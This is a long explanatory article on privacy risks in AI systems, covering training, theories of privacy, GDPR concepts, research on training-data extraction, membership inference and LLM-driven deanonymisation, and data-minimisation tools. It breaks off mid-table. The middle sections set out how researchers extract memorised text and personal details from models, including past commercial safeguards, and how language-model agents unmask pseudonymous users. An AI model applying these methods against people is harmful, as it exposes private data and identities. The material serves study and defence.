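# Protecting personal privacy in AI systems: technical safeguards, ethics and data-protection law

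## What does privacy mean when a machine learns from people's data?

Privacy in artificial intelligence concerns the information about people that developers use to build AI systems, the information that users type into those systems, and what the systems later disclose or allow someone to infer. The legal term for such information is personal data, which means any information about a living person who is, or could be, identified from it.

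Data-protection rules developed around records kept in files and databases, where the person a record describes can ask to see or correct it. An AI model trained on that record usually contains no copy that anyone could open and read. But the record has still changed the model, which sometimes reproduces the record's words, so privacy depends on more than who holds the file.

### What training does

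A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data-protection authorities agree on how to read the law, gives lawyers a working description of a neural network in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The network consists of layers of connected nodes, with a weight on each connection. Training adjusts these weights until the network produces the right output most of the time.

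A training example is one item that a model learns from. For a program that sorts photographs, it might be a picture with the correct label. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, it is a stretch of text in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one).

Suppose a training text contains the words "I have stopped taking my sertraline" (an antidepressant), and the model, given everything up to "my", assigns the last word a probability of 2 per cent. The training program converts this into a penalty, the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability. Here that is about 3.9; had the model given the word an even chance, it would be about 0.7. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one number for every weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, so the program moves the weight a small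 step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Over billions of examples, these steps produce a model that writes fluent text. One person's contribution is normally tiny and mixes with everyone else's. Still, each gradient is calculated from particular texts, and the weights are the sum of such calculations. The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when the developer never meant the model to produce them, a problem known as memorisation.

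An AI system combines a model with a user interface and often a search tool, a memory and a log of conversations. Personal data can leak from any of these.

### One patient's words, from the clinic to the model

Suppose a pregnant patient writes to her clinic through its web portal. She has stopped taking her antidepressant, and she mentions that her mother had the same illness. Months earlier, she asked about the drug on a public forum.

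When the data is collected, the clinic's staff can read the message, and in many set-ups the firm that hosts the portal can too. Anyone can read the forum post, and a web scraper, a program that copies public pages in bulk, can copy it. In the EDPB's terms, the message is first-party data because the clinic got it from the person it concerns. The post becomes third-party data once a developer has scraped it. By the same test, the remark about the mother is third-party data even when the clinic holds it, because she didn't supply it.

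A developer now trains a general language model on the forum post and a vast number of other pages, a stage called pre-training. The engineers and contractors who clean the data can read the post. The patient will probably never learn that these people had access to it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, notes that the developers of most leading systems do not disclose where their training data came from. Once the model is released, anyone who can question it or download its weights has some chance, usually small, of recovering text from the training set.

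Next, a software company adapts the general model to customer correspondence by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of data. The clinic has contributed its patients' messages to this collection. The company's staff can read the messages, and the messages shape weights that every customer of the company will use. Du and colleagues consider fine-tuning data more exposed than pre-training data because the collections are far smaller and training often passes over them several times.

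The patient then uses a finished assistant herself, and her question goes to the operator's servers as a prompt. The system may also fetch documents from a private database, such as her earlier correspondence, and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. None of this changes the model's weights. But the operator can read both the question and the answer unless it has taken special measures, and researchers have extracted private text from such databases by querying the assistant.

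A conversation with a chatbot usually stays on the operator's servers after it ends. People confide in chatbots to get better advice, so a chat history can reveal habits, preferences and secrets that no single message would. Employees who review conversations, hackers, and authorities with the legal power to demand the history may read it. How long the operator keeps it depends on its terms, the user's settings and the law.

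Finally, if those terms allow it, the operator selects stored conversations as training examples for its next model. The EDPB distinguishes a model's development phase from its deployment phase, and this step moves data from deployment back into development. The patient's question, which she wrote to get an answer, is now also used to train a model.

### Privacy as control, and privacy as appropriate flow

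Which of these steps wronged her? That depends on what privacy is.

The American social scientist Alan Westin gave the best-known answer in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as the claim of a person, group or institution to decide when and how others receive information about them, and how much. Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, says this idea of control deeply influenced data-protection law, but points out that the definition continues for several more sentences. Westin also described privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal into one of four states: solitude, intimacy within a small group, anonymity among strangers, and reserve, in which other people tactfully respect what one would rather not say. Each person continually balances withdrawal against an equally strong wish to take part in society. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, extended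 the claim to cover how others use the information. This addition matters a good deal for AI because it lets a patient object to training on her message even if nobody new reads it.

A well-known problem with the control account is that someone who freely tells the world everything has exercised perfect control, yet many critics would say she has chosen to give up her privacy. Austin is concerned with the choices people are offered, and thinks that an emphasis on informed consent can miss the point, just as better nutrition labels do not help anyone eat well in a neighbourhood where no shop sells fresh vegetables. Westin partly conceded this in 2003 when he observed that people in economic or social need must disclose information or go without, which is close to the position of a patient who needs treatment.

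Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, addressed surveillance in public places, where older theories gave unsatisfactory answers because the people being watched were in plain view. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argued that people care about whether information flows appropriately, and denied that the right to privacy is a right to control information or to restrict access to it. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as medicine, schooling or friendship. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a paper critical of the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, though American state law still rests largely on notice and choice.

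According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a norm has five parameters, and a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. Four are easy to grasp: the sender, the recipient, the subject and the type of information. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the condition on which the information passes. Consent is one such condition. Others are confidence, legal compulsion, purchase and reciprocity. A street camera, for instance, may film only what any passer-by could see, but it removes reciprocity, because the people it films cannot see who is watching. For the patient's message the parameters look like this:

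| Parameter | Message to the clinic | Same message in the company's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The clinic |
| Recipient | Her doctor and the clinic's staff | A software company |
| Subject | The patient and her mother | The patient and her mother |
| Type of information | Pregnancy, medication, family history | Pregnancy, medication, family history |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Under a commercial contract |

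Suppose the clinic asked the patient, through its portal, whether it could share her messages with technology partners to develop new products. She read the question, did not mind, and agreed. The company then used the messages to build a customer-service assistant for shops. On the control account of privacy, nobody has wronged her, because she decided who would get the information and for what. This assumes that her choice was free and informed, which is a big assumption.

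Contextual integrity leads to the opposite conclusion. The recipient and the transmission principle have both changed, so the flow presumptively violates medical norms. Stopping there would condemn every useful novelty, so Nissenbaum goes on to weigh the interests of those affected, then ethical and political values, then the purposes of the context itself. The purposes of medicine matter most here. Patients who fear where their words will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. A better assistant for shops has no medical benefit to offset that harm. The patient's agreement does not solve this problem, and her mother never agreed at all.

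The verdicts reverse if the clinic sends the messages to a public health agency without asking the patient, and the agency uses them to train a model to spot harmful side effects in pregnancy. The patient has lost control of the messages, but Nissenbaum allows the aims of health care to override a patient's preferences. Her example is sharing information with health officials so that they can trace toxic chemicals or contain disease.

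Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to machine learning. If the clinic trains a model in-house, the information reaches no new recipient, and the five parameters barely change. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, use, and Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that it might be necessary. Inference is a harder problem, because mouse clicks and bare coordinates mean nothing in themselves and so no norm governs them, yet a system can derive facts from them that people would guard closely. Another objection, which Nissenbaum takes seriously, is that long-standing norms may simply be the ones that suit the powerful. For AI training, then, control is the better guide when someone who already has the data puts it to a new use, while contextual integrity works better for new recipients and for people who were never asked, like the mother.

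### The vocabulary of the GDPR

European law draws on both ideas. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also binds organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 4 defines the regulation's terms and appears in *CHAPTER I* of the text published by Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD.

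The data subject is the person whom personal data describe. A person can be identified indirectly, and the EDPB's *What is personal data?*, a guide for organisations, gives a booking reference as an example. Processing covers practically anything done with data, from collection to erasure, so it includes training. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor acts on the controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller, and the firm that only hosts its portal is a processor. The software company that trains its own product has set its own purpose, which suggests that it is a controller too. Pseudonymised data cannot be attributed to a particular person without extra information, which the holder must keep separately, as when the clinic replaces names with codes and locks away the key. Data are anonymous, and fall outside the regulation, if nobody can identify anyone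 from them by means reasonably likely to be used.

These definitions are under political review. In October 2026 the EU's member states settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. They agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

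Article 5, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, sets out the principles that govern all processing:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis, treat people fairly and tell them what you are doing.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for stated purposes and do not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: use only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: keep data correct, and fix or erase what is wrong.
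- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance with all of the above.

Control appears in the regulation as consent, one of six legal bases for processing. Article 6(4), on reusing data for a new purpose, comes close to contextual integrity. It requires the controller to consider, among other things, the context in which it collected the data and its relationship with the people concerned. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data, which include data on health, religion, sexuality and political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by professionals under a duty of secrecy, and the clinic can rely on it to answer the patient's message. A company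 building an assistant for shops would need a different exception.

### Privacy, security and confidentiality

People often use "security" and "confidentiality" interchangeably, but the GDPR gives some reason to keep them apart. Security means keeping unauthorised people out of the data and keeping the data intact. If criminals wipe the clinic's message archive, that is a personal data breach under Article 4, even if nobody has read the messages. Confidentiality is the duty of someone who receives information in trust not to pass it on. A receptionist who tells a neighbour about the pregnancy breaks that duty, even though the receptionist was allowed to open the record and no security measure failed.

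Privacy is the wider question of whether anyone should have the information or use it in this way. The software company could encrypt the patient's messages, give only two engineers access and never let a sentence reach an outsider, and it would still have violated her privacy if it should not have trained an AI shop assistant on medical correspondence.

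## What can a model reveal or work out about a person?

A model trained on patients' messages may reveal them. Someone who questions the model might get a message back word for word, which researchers call extraction. Someone who already has a copy of a message might find out whether it was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Other users may have no interest in the training data and instead paste a stranger's forum posts into a chatbot to ask where the writer lives or who the writer is.

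| Route | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | Must the training data include the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model, and sometimes the opening words of a text | The rest of the text | Yes |
| Membership inference | A complete record and access to the model | Whether the developer trained on that record | This is what the attacker wants to know |
| Inference about a person | Things the person has written or done | Facts the person did not state, or a name | No |

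An agent that can open someone's mail may also reveal what it reads there, but this risk depends on its permissions and has little to do with its training.

### Memorisation and extraction

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can memorise and reproduce particular texts even when it barely overfits on average. Around that time, many researchers expected large language models to leak very little. They associated leaks with overfitting, where a model predicts its training data much better than new data, and models that go through an enormous collection of text only once or a few times barely overfit. The researchers studied GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and whose loss on the training text was only about 10 per cent lower than on new text. They generated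 a large amount of text with it, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were exact copies of training text. In the most sensitive case, the model produced a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The person had already made these details public by posting them as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still considered the output a violation of contextual integrity, since a chatbot could give the person's phone number to a user who had asked about something else. Models can also reveal memorised text without being attacked. The researchers found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

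To grade such cases, they counted the documents that contain the text. A string is k-eidetic memorised ("eidetic" refers to photographic memory) if it meets two conditions:

- some prompt exists after which the string is the model's most likely continuation;
- the string appears in at most k training examples.

For GPT-2, each training example is a whole web page, so k counts pages, and a phone number that appears five times on one page and nowhere else has k = 1. Memorisation is more worrying when k is low. GPT-2 could complete a San Francisco address with the correct postcode, but this isn't a privacy concern because it had presumably learned the postcode from many pages. A private person's phone number may be on only one or two. Under this definition, any sentence would count as memorised if the prompt asked the model to repeat it, so researchers use short prompts.

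Nobody can try every possible prompt, so most later studies use a simpler test, which *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard method. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts the passage as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues used a version of this test to find out what increases memorisation. They mainly studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The models had to reproduce 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The models reproduced passages that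 occurred hundreds of times in the Pile far more often than those that occurred only a few times. Longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages when given a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent when given a 450-token prompt.

These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately filled their sample with repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile as a whole. To check how much of the result was guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

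Repetition increases memorisation because each copy of a passage produces another gradient step in roughly the same direction. One step makes "sertraline" slightly more probable after "I have stopped taking my". A few hundred steps can make the whole sentence the most likely continuation. Larger models probably memorise more because they have more weights in which to store such details without worsening their other predictions. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates, but the GPT-Neo models still reproduced some passages that occurred only a few times.

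The 50-token test gives the tester half of the passage, which an outsider usually lacks. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish discoverable memorisation, which testers find by prompting with training data, from extractable memorisation, which an outsider could recover without that data. Earlier studies had suggested that far less training data was extractable than discoverable. The attack on GPT-2, for example, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001 per cent of the training set. Nasr and colleagues found that part of this gap arose because models had been producing far more training text than earlier researchers could identify. They recovered gigabytes of training text from open models and closed commercial ones.

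### Books and phone numbers

The highest recent extraction rates are for books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download. In August and September 2025 Ahmed and colleagues then tested commercial models, which have safeguards against copying. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies. They chose mainly books that Llama had memorised heavily, but most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

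A famous novel is close to a worst case for memorisation because the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it, whereas a patient's message may exist only once. The book results show that safeguards on a commercial model do not reliably stop it from reproducing long memorised texts, but those results are a poor guide to how often such a model would output a phone number.

The most detailed recent figures for personal data come from open models. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would reproduce personally identifiable information (PII). The researchers collected English web passages that lead up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number. They gave each model the 200 tokens before the item and counted how often it reproduced the item exactly.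 They then repeated the test with the prompts translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The table gives their results for two of the models.

| Model | Item (number of prompts) | Recovered from English prompts | Recovered from French translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Twitter handles (9,005) | 1,020 | 426 |
| GPT-J 6B | Email addresses (4,695) | 726 | 121 |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone numbers (3,000) | 495 | 18 |
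| Llama 3.2 3B | Twitter handles (9,005) | 548 | 492 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Email addresses (4,695) | 329 | 195 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phone numbers (3,000) | 388 | 111 |

Phone numbers had the highest recovery rate on the English prompts in five of the seven models. GPT-J recovered 16.5 per cent of the phone numbers and 11 per cent of the handles. Nazare and colleagues describe handles as the most exposed type of data, which is true of the number recovered.

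GPT-J's developers trained it on the collection that these passages came from. Meta has not confirmed the same for Llama. The researchers searched the web for 600 of the translations and found no exact copy, so neither model is likely to have trained on them. A developer who tests for leaks only in English will therefore miss some. Translation reduced recovery much less for Llama, which Meta trained on many languages, than for GPT-J, whose training was mostly in English. For the multilingual models, changing the wording reduced recovery more than changing the language did. Paraphrasing the English prompts cut the number of handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original count, and paraphrasing in another language cut it to about a tenth.

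How many of these items did the models really memorise? A model that receives the name Anna Berg can guess anna.berg@gmail.com without ever having trained on the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer each prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest stretch shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

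Researchers tested whether three multilingual models could recover email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered about 1.1 per cent of the email addresses and 0.2 per cent of the phone numbers. The researchers also measured how closely text in the prompt matched each address or number. For example, if a prompt includes a ten-digit fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last digit, the overlap is 0.9. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers excluded prompts with high overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. The models could also reconstruct details that were not in their training data if the prompt contained enough of a hint.

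Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the risk from memorisation. Their objection is fairly strong for the Twitter handles, which often resemble a username already mentioned on the page. It is harder to reconcile with the drop after paraphrasing. A paraphrase normally keeps the names, so models that were only guessing from names should still have succeeded in most of the same cases. The objection also matters less to the person whose address is revealed, because a correct guess discloses it just as much as memorisation does.

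Fine-tuning on private mail offers a more direct test. In another study led by Xiaoyu Luo, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, gave several models one pass over the Enron emails, a public archive of a collapsed energy company's correspondence. When they tested for an email address, they left out prompts that contained any other email address, which removes one source of hints. They also allowed for repeated attempts. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a passage that fails to appear once may appear later. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts n needed for at least one success with probability p is

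n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A passage with q = 0.1 per cent takes 693 attempts for an even chance and about 2,300 for a 90 per cent chance.

The researchers allowed 10,000 attempts on each of 3,000 prompts per type of data. From an ordinary language model with 1.1 billion parameters, which writes from left to right, they had at least an even chance of recovering each of 213 email addresses and 5 phone numbers. A diffusion language model of the same size, which fills in hidden words in any order, yielded 16 addresses and no phone numbers. Diffusion models still aren't safe, since one with 8 billion parameters yielded 179 addresses and 23 phone numbers, though it had also trained on far more text. Most chatbots use ordinary language models, for which a single pass over a mail archive exposed about 7 per cent of the tested addresses.

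### Membership inference

Suppose a clinic that treats only addiction fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages. Anyone who can show that a particular message was in the training data learns that its writer was a patient there, even without extracting any text from the model.

The crudest way to test whether a message was in a model's training set is to measure the model's loss on it and treat a low loss as a sign that it was. But every decent model gives a low loss to common phrases such as "Please find the invoice attached". A better test compares the model with a reference model that did not train on the text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that text that is likely under both models is just easy to predict, while text that is likely only under the target model suggests memorisation.

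The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, makes this comparison precise. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have trained on the message and others have not, and records the loss that each gives it. The attacker then measures the loss in the target model and calculates

ratio = probability of this loss if the model trained on the message ÷ probability of this loss if it did not

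Suppose the patient's message has an average loss of about 2.0 in the reference models that trained on it and about 2.6 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.1. If the losses follow bell curves, a model that trained on the message is about 20 times as likely to produce that result as one that didn't. For the invoice sentence, both groups might average 1.0, so the ratio would be near 1 and the attacker would learn nothing.

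Training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers have used weaker attacks that don't need reference models, and their published results conflict. Several studies reported good results by treating texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. But texts from different periods differ in vocabulary. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), who review the dispute in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, report that a program that only counts words can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly without using the model. When researchers draw both groups from the same source, the weak attacks do little better than guessing. Du and colleagues attribute this largely to pre-training, where a model is typically trained on each text once and the variety of the collection dilutes the effect of any one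 example.

That left open whether the models were hard to attack or the attacks were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each main attack used 128 reference models. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

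LiRA clearly beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. The larger models had also trained on more text, as is usual. When the researchers kept the amount of text fixed, larger models were easier to attack, so the lower score doesn't mean that size protects people. Repetition again increased exposure, with an AUC of 0.744 for a model that went through half of a dataset twice and 0.620 for one that went through all of it once. Passages from late in training were also easier to detect. For many passages, the result depended on the random order in which the model had received its training data, so the attack would be weak evidence about any one person.

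Of the 1,000 passages that the attack scored as most likely to be in the training data, Hayes and colleagues also found that 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But they could not extract any of them with realistic effort. Even the most exposed passage would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues found a similarly weak link between membership scores and extraction when they used the scores to pick out the true continuation of a training passage from a set of candidates. Most of the scores worked about as well as choosing the continuation with the highest probability.

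If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage an 80 per cent chance, it will produce the whole passage about once in 70,000 attempts. A slight fall in loss can therefore reveal that a passage was in the training data long before extracting it becomes practical. Showing that a model won't reproduce its training data doesn't show that membership in that data is secret.

Pre-training data currently have some protection because strong attacks are expensive, and few outsiders could train 128 copies of a leading model. That protection may not last. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* presents an attack that doesn't require attackers to train their own reference model. It concentrates on the tokens that the target model predicts wrongly, where the signal is stronger, and needs only two model runs per text, compared with about 101 for an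 earlier method. Attackers can also combine weak signals from many sentences to judge whether a developer used a whole document, a method Du and colleagues describe as reliable. Fine-tuning data have less protection, so the risk is greater for the addiction clinic than for the owner of a web page.

How much a positive result means also depends on how common members are among the texts that the attacker tests. Take an attack that correctly flags 5 per cent of members (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members (the false-positive rate). If m is the share of candidates that are members, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

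precision = (m × 0.05) / (m × 0.05 + (1 − m) × 0.01)

| Candidates tested | Members among them | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |

Researchers usually run their experiments with equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An attacker with good reason to suspect the people on a short list is in a similar position. Someone who used the same attack on the messages of a whole city to find the clinic's patients would be closer to the second row, and about 199 of every 200 accusations would be false.

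### People who were never in the training data

Leaving a person's messages out of training prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still work out facts about her from text in its prompt. The patient's forum account might mention a late tram in one post, her nursing course in another and her due date in a third. Together, the posts narrow down who she is and where she lives, even though she never gave her name or her city.

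People could be identified from data without names before language models existed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to work by Latanya Sweeney, who showed that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later linked some of the film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of preferences per person. Both results relied on combinations of ordinary facts that few people share.

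These methods needed structured data, such as a table with a column for birth dates or a rating for each film. Most online writing lacks this structure, and a human investigator may need hours to piece it together. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, showed that language models could infer personal attributes such as location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. The models used clues that a skilled reader would also notice, but they made the work far cheaper. In 2025 Du and colleagues worked with others to build AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating language-model agents. They reported accuracy between 85 and 92 per cent in extracting attributes from pseudonymous accounts, though Lermen and colleagues point out that they still searched for the real names by hand.

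Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. They needed to know the right answers without exposing people who want to stay hidden. In some tests, they used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and chose users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then checked whether software could match the accounts to the profiles again. In other tests, they split one Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. They also examined partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they use AI.

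In the table below, recall is the number of people the software correctly identified, as a share of all those it could have identified. Precision is again the share of its answers that were right.

| Task | People tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 | 90% | 67% |
| Find a LinkedIn user's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News | 987 | 99% | 45% |
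| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later posts, a year apart, among 10,000 candidates | 5,000 | 99% | About 33% |
| Match a Reddit user's film posts in different communities among 9,781 candidates | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |
| Name a scientist from a redacted interview | 33 | 82% | 27% |

The web search cost between one and four dollars per person. On the LinkedIn task, language models far outperformed a method adapted from the Netflix study, which achieved a recall of 0.1 per cent at the same precision. They did much worse on the film posts, where the software could use only opinions about films and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. When the required precision was lowered to 90 per cent, recall rose from 3.1 per cent for people with one film in common to 48.1 per cent for people with ten or more.

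The interviews are the only test in the table for which the researchers had no verified answers. The software named 11 of the 33. The researchers rejected two of the names because they conflicted with details in the interview, and judged the other nine correct by their own reading. The Hacker News answers are certain, but people who link their accounts to their real names probably take less care over what they reveal, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to more cautious people, because well-calibrated software should not make more wrong guesses about them than about careless people.

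In the account-matching results above, the pool always contained the right account. Someone searching for a colleague's secret account doesn't know whether one exists, so base rates matter here too. The researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their software could still find 9 per cent of those people with 90 per cent precision. That estimate is uncertain because it requires the software to name a wrong person in only about one in a million cases where no match exists. The researchers tested 5,000 such cases, too few to measure so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would fall to about 4 per cent. Mass unmasking of strangers is therefore less certain to work than a search for one person known to have an account.

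Removing names from a text before publishing it gives uneven protection. Among the studies that Lermen and colleagues review, Xin and colleagues found that commercial tools for removing personal details left enough context in medical records and chatbot conversations for someone with background knowledge to infer sensitive facts. But Nyffenegger and colleagues found that models that re-identified people at high rates from Wikipedia text struggled to do so from anonymised court decisions.

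## How can developers collect and keep less personal data?

Data minimisation, one of the GDPR's principles, calls for developers to limit the personal data they collect and keep. A model cannot memorise a phone number that its developer never gave it. The most detailed official advice on applying this principle to AI is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which cover scraping by private organisations. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

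Their suggestions follow the order of a data pipeline. Before collecting anything, developers should consider whether synthetic (artificial) data would do, define precise collection criteria and inventory the data. They should filter out certain categories of data and skip websites that typically contain sensitive data or clearly refuse scraping. After collection, they can search for identifiers by their format, replace real data with synthetic data where feasible, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest. *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Web Scraping in the Context of Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, points out that none of this rules out training on large volumes of data.

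### Deciding what to collect

Collection criteria are easiest to write when the developer already holds the data and has a narrow task. The guidelines don't cover that case, but the same duty applies. For example, a clinic that wants an assistant to book appointments could fine-tune a model on only the past year's folder of booking messages. This would keep a patient's message about her antidepressant, stored in another folder, out of the training set.

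A developer who crawls the open web knows much less in advance about what the data will contain. The law blog Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the EDPB asks for precise criteria and category filters while conceding that a developer running an untargeted crawl may not know what it has collected. The objection is sound for a stray medical detail on a cookery blog but weaker for whole sites, since a developer can crawl a small sample first and then block patient forums, people-search directories and children's sites by web address.

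Many sites also use robots.txt, a text file, to tell crawlers which pages they may copy, though crawlers can ignore it. A site may change the file after a crawler has visited, so an old web archive may contain pages whose owners now refuse copying. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to an older collection of educational web pages, which removed 8 per cent of its tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers filtered its training data in the same way.

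Excluding sites that refuse crawling does not keep out copies of their text published elsewhere. In Fan and colleagues' collection, it reduced the share of documents containing a long run of words from the *New York Times* site only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Robots.txt also records only the site owner's wishes, so a patient who posts on a forum that allows crawlers cannot use it to refuse collection of her posts.

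### Finding identifiers in the text

The next step is to search the collected text for names, numbers and addresses. Three kinds of software do this, often in combination.

**Pattern matching** looks for text in a fixed format, such as the characters, @ sign and domain name of an email address. A checksum, an arithmetic test that valid card numbers must pass, can weed out random numbers. Pattern matching is fast and works well on rigid formats. In one set of tests in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules had an F1 score of 100 per cent on email addresses and 95.5 per cent on bank cards. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. But an order number can have the same format as a card number, and names have no fixed format.

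**Named-entity recognition** uses a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations based on the surrounding words. It can find "Anna Berg" in a sentence, but it will often also mark the name of a novelist or of a street named after someone. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft developed, combines this method with pattern matching.

**Model-based detectors** learn from examples of personal data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop, has eight categories, including private phone numbers, private dates and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter scores each token as the beginning, middle or end of an item in each category, a complete item by itself, or none of these. A second step then picks the best valid sequence of labels, so that an item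 can't end before it begins. The filter can use context to mask a private person's phone number but not a company's. It can also mask harmless details. In OpenAI's sample email, it masks the names and phone number but also a product's launch date, which identifies nobody.

Test results vary widely with the text. OpenAI reported its own result for the filter, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 public datasets. *PIIBench* (2026) and *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) include tests of Presidio. Precision and recall in these tests depend on which items each test's makers labelled as personal data.

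| Tool | Text | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic, several languages | 94% | 98% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic medical questions | 32% | 82% | Uppala |
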